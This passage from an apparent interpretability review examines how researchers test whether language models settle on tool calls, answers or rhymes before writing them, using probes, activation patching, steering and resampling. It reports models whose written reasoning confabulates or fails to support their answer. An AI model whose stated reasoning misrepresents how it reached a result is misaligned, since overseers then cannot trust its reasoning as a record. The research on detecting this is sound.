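The control has to target the suspected shortcut, as it does in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). The probes in that paper predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin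 of about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B. For tool calls, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels separately among prompts that list a suitable tool and among prompts that don't.

### Comparing prompts of the same kind

A simpler remedy is to test the probe within a single category of task. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) sorts its tasks into easy ones that a model can mostly solve without tools, hard ones that it almost never can, and medium ones where it sometimes fails. A probe that predicted which medium tasks would lead to a tool call would reveal more about the model than one that separated easy tasks from hard ones.

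*Why2Speak*, from August 2026, studies an assistant that follows a conversation among several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The examples where it should speak came from scenarios written with a gap to fill, such as a factual error to correct, while many of the examples where it should stay silent came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe tested on the whole mixture could succeed just by telling these two kinds of conversation apart, so the researchers also tested probes within families of similar scenarios. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the input text alone.

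| Policy and position | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, before it starts | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, after it ends | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to decide at once | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the reasoning began, the probe outperformed the text baseline by only 0.033, which is within the variation between test splits. Its AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning and rose only at the end. The researchers conclude that this policy forms its decision while it reasons. The late figure should be treated with some caution, because the model may have written its conclusion by then.

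They also trained a probe to tell which of five kinds of gap the conversation contained, which is a property of the input. Its balanced accuracy was highest before the reasoning, at 0.506 against 0.20 for guessing, and fell to 0.335 by the end. So the early state contained useful information about the situation, but very little about what the model would do.

The researchers say that the model trained to decide at once commits before any explanation, where "commits" again means that a probe can predict the decision. The next token indicates whether the model will speak, so we would expect the state that produces that token to predict it almost perfectly. The result does show that the method can detect a decision when one is about to appear, which makes the weak result before reasoning more informative.

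The weak result may not generalise, since it comes from only 196 examples with short reconstructed contexts. On complete conversations, the researchers found a modest early signal beyond the text, and they describe the original result as specific to the kind of input. *Why2Speak* and Esakkiraja and colleagues studied different tasks and models, so both results can be right. The comparison shows that an early AUROC on a mixed set of prompts doesn't by itself establish that a probe has detected a choice.

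### Changing one word

Researchers can control for more of the prompt by using minimal pairs, pairs of prompts that differ in one small respect but lead to different outcomes. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) made 500 such pairs for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. Both prompts in a pair have the same coding task, tool and instructions, but one might ask the model to *write* a function and the other to *discuss* it. The researchers kept only pairs in which the first prompt made the model open a tool call and the second made it reply in ordinary text.

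Since both prompts list the same tool, its presence can't explain the difference. At layer 24, copying the prompt-final activations from the "write" version into the "discuss" version produced a call every time. Adding the average difference in activations between the two versions to the "discuss" version did the same, and subtracting it from the "write" version prevented every call. This intervention applied the difference once, at its natural size and at a single token, unlike that of Esakkiraja and colleagues.

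The two prompts in the pair still differ in their verb, and any reader would expect "discuss" to call for a written reply. Gong and colleagues addressed this with requests that contain no such verb, such as a remark that the user hasn't done something yet. Subtracting the same direction suppressed 93.1% of the calls these requests produced. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, it suppressed 36.7% of calls. A random direction of the same size suppressed 1.5%.

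The researchers attribute the tool call to a default set by the prompt's template. With neutral requests, the average probability of opening a call was 0.85, and analysis verbs cut it to 0.004. Removing the template for formatting a call almost eliminated calls. On their account, verbs like "discuss" activate features that signal that a tool is unnecessary and override the default. Assessing that no tool is needed is close to interpreting the request, although here the assessment directly affects the next token. Because that token opens the call, the experiment can't show whether the state would have persisted through several hundred tokens of reasoning.

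### When the model chooses the wrong tool

If a model always picked the tool that the request calls for, a probe for the right tool and a probe for the model's choice would make the same predictions. Their predictions differ when the model picks the wrong tool.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to read off which tool a request needs. They averaged the prompt-final states of a few example requests for each tool, then assigned each new request to the tool with the most similar average. On BFCL, this method identified the right tool for 75% of requests in the base version of Gemma 3 4B (before instruction training). But the model itself wrote the right tool only 3% of the time, so it's hard to see how the 75% could reflect its choices.

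In an earlier abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, the researchers took results like this to show that base models encode the right tool before they can produce it. In the later version, they add a comparison with a small text encoder that saw only the request, without the list of tools, and found the right tool 81% of the time. They now say that the readout may reflect the text alone.

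They then looked at wrong tool calls on MetaTool, where each request comes with ten similar tools. The table shows how many of each model's wrong choices each method predicted. "Closest description" picks the tool whose description best matches the request.

| Model | Wrong calls | Its own state | Text encoder | Closest description | Another model's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 274 | 156 | 73 | 106 | 94 (Llama) |
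| Llama 3.1 8B | 227 | 104 | 67 | 97 | 94 (Gemma) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 282 | 62 | 67 | 104 | 125 (Gemma) |

Gemma's own state clearly predicted its mistakes best, so it contained information that neither the text encoder nor the other model's state supplied. Llama's own state had a small advantage over the closest alternative. For Qwen, Gemma's state correctly predicted twice as many of the wrong choices as Qwen's own state did. The researchers chose some of these comparisons after seeing the data, so the details need confirmation.

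In a related test, the researchers reordered the ten tools and kept only the requests on which the model's answer changed. A method that uses only the request and the set of tools can't predict such a change. Gemma's last-layer state matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer given under the other order 75 times. Qwen's matched each 76 times. Llama's matched them 92 and 80 times, respectively, which fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. Even for Gemma, they leave open whether the state reflects a decision or the model's interpretation of the request and the list.

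### Predicting one model from another

The most direct way to separate a model's own tendency from what any reader could see in the prompt is to use another model as the reader. If a probe on model B's state predicts model A's behaviour as well as a probe on A's own state does, the prediction need not depend on anything specific to A.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version of this test. It used the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and its chat version to predict tokens up to three steps ahead, both in each model's own text and in the other's. The base model's states predicted the chat model's text better than the chat model's states predicted the base model's text. So a model's hidden states can help predict text another model will write.

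In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) apply the test to whether a model will answer correctly. They divide the information in a state into a public part, such as the topic of the question, and a private part, such as whether this model can recall the fact. They trained probes on the end-of-question states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to predict each model's success. On the full test sets, a model's own states had no general advantage in predicting its success. In maths, other models' states and a text-embedding model predicted success just as well.

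This doesn't rule out private information, because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A sign that Gemma will fail is therefore also a fair sign that Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues addressed this by training on all the questions but testing only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own state had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it still had no advantage in maths.

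Testing only on disagreements puts the other model's state at a disadvantage, because any information it carries about that model's own success now favours the wrong prediction. But that information would itself be private, so the gap is still evidence that some private information exists. The absence of a gap in maths is harder to dismiss because the test conditions favoured finding one.

A similar test applies to models' explicit predictions about themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. It also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data the other had learned from. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. Earlier studies of this kind have had mixed results, according to the paper.

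If a probe fails the cross-model test, its accuracy can't establish that the model has made an early decision, but the model may still have made one. Two models with similar training may have the same tendencies, and each model's state may then predict what both will do. Passing is also limited evidence, because predicting whether a model will remember a fact doesn't show that it has decided anything.

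The test would suit tool calls well. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran two models on the same benchmarks. They could collect the prompts on which Qwen3-4B called a tool and GLM-Z1-9B didn't, or the reverse, and check whether each model's prompt-final state predicted its own action better than the other model's state did. If so, the probe would have found a tendency of that model, though that tendency might still be only a bias in its outcome probability.

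## Whether the early state causes the outcome

Even if a probe detects a tendency specific to one model, the model may not use that information. To show that an early state works like a decision, researchers need evidence for three claims. First, a probe can read the outcome from the state. Second, the model uses that information, so changing it changes the outcome. Third, if the state is to count as a plan, the information also guides the intermediate steps towards the outcome.

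Hanna and Ameisen give examples that distinguish whether a later token is predictable, whether the model uses a representation of it, and whether that representation guides the tokens in between. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan to count. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent *Austin* at the word *Texas*, and erasing that representation may stop it from writing *Austin*, which would show that the model uses it. But the next word is *is* whatever the capital is called, so the representation doesn't guide the choice of *is*.

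### Copying a state from one run into another

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses a state. It needs a donor prompt and a recipient prompt that lead to different outcomes, such as a call to the weather service and an ordinary answer.

1. The researchers run the model on the donor prompt and save its activations at a chosen token and layer.
2. They run it on the recipient prompt and overwrite the activations at the matching place with the saved ones.
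3. They let the model continue, and check whether the outcome has moved towards the donor's.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define the effect as a difference between two runs on the same recipient prompt x:

effect = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x).

Here a is the recipient's activation, a′ is the donor's, and m is the measured outcome, such as the probability of a call. If the recipient prompt leads to a call in 10% of replies without patching and 75% with it, the effect is 65 percentage points.

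Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations. Researchers choose the multiple, and a large enough one can push the model into states that no real prompt produces. If the answer then flips, the direction can affect the outcome, but the much smaller differences that occur naturally along it may not. Patching doesn't require choosing a multiple, because it inserts values the model computed for a real prompt.

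Patching replaces everything in the state at once, so a successful patch doesn't show which part changed the outcome. A failed patch is also hard to interpret, because the model can still attend to earlier tokens of the recipient prompt and may recover the original outcome from them.

### Steering answers to yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues used steering to argue that models often fix an answer before writing any reasoning. They studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. In Anachronisms, the model says whether a sentence about a historical event contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In Logical Deduction, it says whether a statement is plausible given clues about the order of objects, such as three books on a shelf. In the other two tasks, it says whether an action is socially acceptable or whether a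 sentence about sport is plausible.

Each task had 500 training questions and 500 test questions, and the researchers sampled all replies at temperature 0.7. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the model's state at the colon. The probe's direction was the average state before a "yes" minus the average state before a "no". The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning and couldn't rely on the letter. The table shows the probe's AUROC at the best layer.

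| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The probes did worst on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on that task, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on Anachronisms. The researchers infer that on Logical Deduction the models mostly work out the answer while reasoning.

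The researchers sampled the replies, so no probe could have scored near 1 if both outcomes had been reasonably likely on many questions. Probes did score near 1 on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, so the outcome probability must have been close to 0 or 1 for nearly every question in them.

On Anachronisms, the probe also detected more than the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.2% of the questions correctly after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that detected only whether the sentence contained an anachronism would have done much worse.

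To test for a causal effect, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote its reply. They pushed the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly, with strengths from 2 to 20 times the difference between the two averages. As a control, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe's.

The probe's direction flipped more answers than random directions did for every model and task. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions affected these larger models less. Random directions generally flipped up to about half the answers as the strength increased, as we would expect from a model that was guessing. At high strengths, many replies no longer contained a readable answer.

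### What the steered models wrote

Cox and colleagues expected the reasoning in flipped replies to go wrong in two ways. In *confabulation*, the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. Another model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

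In a random sample of 200 judged replies, the judge model, GPT-5-mini, labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. It labelled the remaining five as sound, although every answer was wrong. When the researchers ran the judge again on the same sample, 81.5% of its labels stayed the same.

The researchers argue that steering didn't simply break the model, because inventing a premise that fits the new answer (confabulation) takes some capability. They also argue that steering didn't work only by changing the reasoning, because the reasoning sometimes still supported the old answer (non-entailment).

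However, they acknowledge that they steered every token after the prompt, including the tokens that stated the answer. Steering could therefore have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" at the last moment, which would also produce replies whose answers don't follow from their reasoning. They suggest that future experiments stop steering before the final answer. The steering also began after the colon, so it didn't change the prompt-final state. The experiment shows that a direction found in that state can affect the answer when applied to later tokens, but it doesn't show that the state affected the answer in ordinary replies.

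The direction may not represent an answer, either. When the researchers converted it into scores for words in the vocabulary, the highest-scoring words tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" on the Anachronisms task. They think the probes detect concepts like "implausible" rather than "my answer is no". They still find it reasonable to call such a concept the pre-committed answer if an observer could infer the answer from it. But a model could represent something as implausible before it has settled on an answer, just as a juror can find a witness's story implausible before settling on a verdict.

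Steering had little success with GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model in the study. Its probes were weaker on every task except Anachronisms, where the AUROC was above 0.9. Even on that task, steering flipped hardly more answers than random directions did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on their chain of thought. Esakkiraja and colleagues did flip tool calls in two other reasoning models, but they steered the prompt as well as the reply.

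### When the written reasoning points the other way

Cox and colleagues also tested how easily changes to the reasoning could change the models' answers. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies and had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The original model then gave a final answer with the edited reasoning in place of its own.

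On Anachronisms, a misleading chain of thought changed 52% of answers for Gemma 2 2B, 62% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 70% for Gemma 2 9B and 78% for the two larger Qwen models. The probe had predicted these models' answers almost perfectly when they wrote their own reasoning. The researchers describe the answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can change them.

Bratman's account also allows an intention to give way to a good enough reason. But the contrary reasoning here was wrong, and the models could do this task well with almost no reasoning. If a model had intended to answer "no", it should have resisted that reasoning more, for example by noticing and correcting the error.

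Predictability was also a poor guide to how well answers resisted misleading reasoning. The probes did about equally well on Social Chemistry and Anachronisms, but misleading reasoning changed fewer answers on Social Chemistry (10% to 38%). GPT-5 may write more convincing false arguments about history than about manners, which may explain part of this difference.

In another test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer straight away. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. The researchers treat this as direct evidence that the answer existed before the reasoning. It shows that the model didn't need the reasoning it had written, but the model could have worked out the answer when asked, since it still had the question.

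The results for Logical Deduction suggest that this sometimes happens. On that task, Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers without the reasoning, but the probe on its earlier state had an AUROC of only 0.690. Either the linear probe missed an answer that was already there, or the model worked out the answer later.

### Choosing between two documents

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) applied similar methods to a model that has to choose between sources. Their prompts contained a question and two documents with incompatible answers. For example, one document said the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 and the other said 1989. The model often gave one of the answers without mentioning the disagreement. Assefa and Cho describe the model in these cases as silently committed to a source.

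In Qwen 0.8B, a single direction predicted which document the answer followed, with an AUROC of 0.994 on new questions. After the order of the documents was swapped, the direction still tracked the position of the document the model used, so it wasn't detecting which answer was true.

But this AUROC comes from activations averaged over the tokens that state the answer. The probes were much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the reply. Commitment here therefore means that a probe can predict the choice while the model is writing it. The result doesn't support the claim that the model chose before it began to reply.

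Steering along this direction changed the choice. Across 200 prompts, the model followed the second document 51.5% of the time without steering. Steering one way raised this to 74.7% of the replies that clearly followed one document, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The researchers steered both the last 32 tokens of the prompt and the tokens around the answer, so, as in the yes-or-no experiments, the effect may have come from the answer tokens.

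The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed the source in 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. Of the 28 changes, 27 went the intended way. This is good evidence of some causal influence, but the influence was too weak to change most choices.

A different outcome was easier to predict early. When the prompt asked Qwen to point out any conflict, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether it would do so with an AUROC of 0.767. Steering the model around the start of its reply, using the most effective combination of directions, made it mention the conflict on 46 of 109 prompts where it had previously ignored this instruction. So one feature of a reply can be predictable early while another becomes predictable only later.

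### Replacing the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen changed the prompt-final state alone, which none of these steering experiments did. Their study followed up on a story experiment by Dong and colleagues, who had predicted from the prompt which animal a model would introduce next. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Their probes predicted the animal well for Llama-3 8B and some of the Qwen-3 models.

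They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied the last-token activations in every layer from one prompt (the donor) into the model's run on the other. This replaces the whole state at that token, so it also determines the first token of the new sentence. If that state settled the animal, the new sentence should have contained the donor's animal.

It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested. In more than 70%, the model still wrote the recipient's original animal. The information the probes found predicts the animal, but the model evidently didn't depend on having it at that token. The recipient's opening sentence remained in the prompt, so the model could work out a suitable animal again from it.

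The researchers also doubt that the words before the animal prepare for it. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals. By their definition, this was not planning, because the early state neither determined the animal nor shaped the text leading up to it.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a better place to look for planning, because the end of a line constrains the words before it. The rhyming experiment described earlier comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined Claude 3.5 Haiku using a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

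Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?* an experiment in which Claude wrote the second line of a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for possible rhymes were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert a feature for a word that didn't rhyme, such as *green*, and get a line that ended with it.

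This experiment supports all three claims. The features indicate a likely last word, suppressing them changes that word, and the phrase "like a starving" disappears along with "rabbit". The experiment doesn't test whether the plan would survive an obstacle. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few examples from one model, which outside researchers can't examine because its weights aren't public.

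Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into two criteria that researchers can apply to other models.

- *Future-token encoding*: a feature at an early position favours a particular later token, which is among the words it promotes most strongly.
- *Precursor influence*: suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one other word on the way, and removes the later token from the reply.

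The model is planning if a feature meets both criteria, and improvising if the feature affects the later token only just before the model writes that token.

Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. The features that promoted *habit* mattered only at the final word, so this model appears to have selected its rhyme only at that point.

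On programming tasks, the same model seemed to plan in some cases and improvise in others. Of 60 tasks that its instruction-tuned version solved, the researchers classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, and couldn't clearly class the rest. The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvising tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On one task it failed, it seemed to have two competing plans, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the correct formula.

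However, the criteria may be too easy to meet. If suppressing a feature changes the next token, the model then continues a different text, and later words will often change for that reason alone. In one task, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The researchers say it was planning the 2 in this formula as early as the word "find" in the instructions. But their prompts open with a standard sentence telling the model to write a function, and "find" comes before the words that say what to compute, so the model couldn't have been planning this formula yet.

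### Do the words before the rhyme prepare for it?

Hanna and Ameisen tested the words in between more directly, in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write *an* if it is going to say *accountant*. The two smallest models always wrote *a*, while the largest chose *an* in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

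Switching off the features for the planned noun made the correct *an* less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely where the model had made a mistake. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed *a*. The researchers think the model relies on the planned noun mainly when it needs *an* instead of the more common *a*. This fits their definition of planning, but the model is planning only one word ahead.

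The researchers found much less evidence of planning in couplets. The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan, then attended to the first line near the end of the second to retrieve the sound they had to match. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce a different rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes, so the models did use the early information.

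To test whether that information had also guided the rest of the line, the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in both cases. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the words of the steered line hadn't made that rhyme more likely. The researchers conclude that these models plan the rhyme but seldom prepare for it with the words that come before, apart from short phrases such as "in the night".

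Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models at a single token near the end of the first line, using the average difference between lines with two different rhymes. Without steering, one model continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

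The researchers also removed the last word from the second lines and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. Although the model had no indication that a rhyme was needed, it still supplied one more often than chance. It completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with their original rhyme. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

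A difference between the two tests may explain some of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed that push, so their test could detect a weaker effect. But one or two words just before the rhyme would be enough to produce a positive result, since "bathed in a golden" makes *light* likely. The model could have chosen those words late in the line, without planning the line from its start.

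### Where the rhyme information is

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Steering the last word can work even if the model hasn't planned a rhyme. It may make the model treat *brick* as if it were *pain*, and the model can look back at that word when it needs a rhyme.

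In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and activation patching to examine this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. For the probes, they collected 1,200 couplets, had each model complete the second line by greedy decoding, and tried to predict the line's rhyming word from the activations at different tokens.

In the largest models of all three families, the probes predicted the rhyming word, about eight tokens ahead, much better from the line break than from the first tokens of the second line. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models appear to gather this information specifically for rhymes. The advantage of the line break over the next token generally grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

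The researchers then patched activations between couplets whose first lines differed only in the last word. In one pair, the first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and ended in *fear* in the other. The second line began "and hoped that" in both. When the researchers patched activations from the *fear* prompt into the *fright* prompt, the model could produce "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with *fear*.

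The researchers tested five such pairs and sampled 20 replies for each. The table shows the percentage of replies that used the donor's rhyme when they patched all layers at one token.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The probes also found the rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but replacing that state barely changed what they wrote. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. From the probe results alone, a researcher would have concluded that all of them had a plan at the line break.

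Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In the early layers, the last word controlled the rhyme. Around layer 30, the last word's influence fell sharply and the line break's rose, reaching 63% at layer 33. This figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs, which ranged from 40% to 90%. The 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%.

The researchers traced the transfer to attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. They ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word, then patched the top ones together. Patching the top three or fewer had almost no effect. To isolate the route from the last word to the line break, they changed only the last word's activations, recorded what the top five heads then passed on, and inserted just that into an unmodified run. This gave the donor's rhyme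 in 57% of replies, nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors on the largest model in each family and found the same pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time, well above the patching result. The gap may partly reflect the different prompts used in the two tests, but a multiple of an average direction can also have a larger effect than a state the model produces naturally. They also acknowledge that the state at the line break might matter only when someone artificially replaces it.

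Even in Gemma-3-27B, the state at the line break may hold only the sound that the next line must match. The first line sets that requirement, so the model can carry it forward without making a choice. The patching test counted any word with the donor's rhyme as a success, and the 20 replies to a patched prompt could have ended in several different words. To show that the model had already picked *appear*, researchers would need to find that the replies kept ending in that word and the words before it changed to suit it.

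## When an outcome settles and how later tokens overturn it

Patching shows what depends on the model's state at one token. But a reply can run to thousands of tokens, and an outcome that is still open at the end of the prompt has to settle somewhere in the reply. Researchers can find where by stopping the reply at different tokens and measuring how likely the outcome is at each one.

### The outcome probability after each token

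Let p_t be the probability of the outcome after the first t tokens of a reply. Researchers can estimate it by resampling from that point. At the end of the prompt it is p_0, which is the p(x) from earlier, and once the reply is complete it is 0 or 1.

The sampler draws each next token w with some probability P(w), and this ties each value of p_t to the next:

p_t = Σ_w P(w) · p_{t+1}(w),

where p_{t+1}(w) is the outcome probability if w comes next. In the umbrella example, suppose that a call to the weather service has probability 0.9 and that the next token is either *Let* (probability 0.8) or *October* (0.2). If a call follows *Let* 95% of the time, it has to follow *October* 70% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9.

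The expected value of p_{t+1} therefore always equals p_t, which makes p_t a martingale. Its value rises and falls as the sampler draws tokens, with no predictable trend, until it ends at 0 or 1.

If p_0 is 0.9, one run in ten must end without a call. We can also work out how often the odds ever become even. Let q be the share of runs in which p_t falls to 0.5 or lower at some point. At least half of those runs end without a call, so q/2 can't be more than 0.1, and q can't be more than 0.2. In general, for any level a below p_0,

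share of runs that ever fall to a or lower ≤ (1 − p_0)/(1 − a),

which here is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Every run that ends without a call also has to pass 0.5 on its way to 0, so q is at least 0.1.

The bound tightens as p_0 approaches 1. If p_0 is 0.99, at most one run in fifty ever falls to even odds, so such an outcome will nearly always stay settled. At 0.9, a large enough sample will include reversals, and finding a few doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

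If we square every change in p_t and add up the squares over a whole reply, the total averages p_0(1 − p_0), which is 0.09 from a start of 0.9 and 0.25 from a start of 0.5. Researchers could use this to check a probe that they apply at every token. If its forecasts move much more than this on average, or drift in a predictable direction, the probe isn't measuring p_t accurately. Reading more of a reply can't make the best possible forecast worse on average, so the early dip in AUROC that Esakkiraja and colleagues found must reflect what their probe could extract at those tokens.

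All of this assumes sampling, since under greedy decoding p_t is 0 or 1 from the start.

### The answer the model would give now

The current answer can behave quite differently from p_t. Suppose a small model has to multiply 47 by 86. If it answered immediately, it might be right 5% of the time, but after writing out the steps it is right 95% of the time. The outcome probability for the correct product, 4,042, is therefore 0.95 before the model writes anything, even though its current answer is nearly always wrong. As the model writes out the steps, its current answer will predictably move towards 4,042, while p_t may hardly change.

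The bound on reversals doesn't apply to the current answer either. A model might choose option A 99% of the time if made to answer now, but still have a 30% chance of finding a mistake and switching to B later.

Researchers usually measure the current answer by *forced answering*. They cut the reasoning short, append the opening words of a final answer and record what the model writes next, or the probability it assigns to each option. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on GPT-OSS-20B in a simple maze game. The model sees a map, reasons and then moves one step left, right, up or down. It has to collect a key before it can pass a locked door. The researchers forced a choice among the four moves at many points in the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions.

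The preferred move changed six times on average before it stabilised, and the median decision stabilised about halfway through the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues call this point action commitment, so commitment here means that the current answer has stopped changing. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice in the reasoning, the forced choice had typically stabilised about 520 tokens before that statement. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's activations had much less effect.

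The average probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. This rise doesn't show that the reasoning was heading for that move from the start because, as with the readiness potential, an average taken backwards from the outcome would rise even if nothing early on pointed towards it.

### Chance, reasoning and new information

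When a forecast fails, what this implies about an earlier decision depends on how it failed.

The strongest evidence against a commitment is a randomly sampled token that changes the outcome. If a reply that opens with *Let* usually leads to a tool call and one that opens with *October* usually doesn't, the model's state before that token hadn't settled whether it would make the call. Such a token also tests for an intention, because a model that intended to get the forecast should be able to recover from an awkward opening word, much as a person who misspeaks goes on to say what they meant. If one token is enough to prevent the call, the state wasn't guiding the reply towards it.

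Reasoning that arrives at a different answer is harder to interpret. If nearly every sampled chain of thought ends at the new answer, as in the multiplication example, the outcome was settled on that answer from the start. The early current answer was only what the model would have said if interrupted, so it would be wrong to say the model had decided on it. In other cases, the model may have made a real decision and then changed it for a good reason, which Bratman's account of intention allows. A reversal for a bad reason is more informative about whether the model had committed, as when the misleading reasoning in the study by Cox and colleagues changed most models' answers on Anachronisms.

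An outcome that changes because of new information from outside is the weakest evidence that the model had not committed earlier. Whether the model tells the user to take an umbrella depends on what the weather service returns, and p_0 averages over the possible forecasts. Before the forecast arrives, the model may have a firm plan to follow it but no plan about the umbrella, like the person who has decided to follow a coin toss. A researcher can distinguish this case from chance by feeding the same forecast into every resampled run. If the recommendation then stops varying, the forecast was responsible for the variation.

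### Forking tokens

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of following an outcome token by token. The paper tested whether GPT-3.5's replies contain *forking tokens*, where sampling another likely token would lead to a very different result.

1. They had the model write one reply, the base path, and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at every position.
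2. At each position, they took every token with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten of them), put it in place of the original and sampled 30 continuations.
3. A second model read the final answer from each continuation.
4. They averaged the answers for each alternative token, then averaged over the tokens according to their probabilities.

This gives a distribution over final answers at every position, with the same structure as the formula for p_t. The researchers then used a statistical model to look for change points, where this distribution shifts abruptly. They analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

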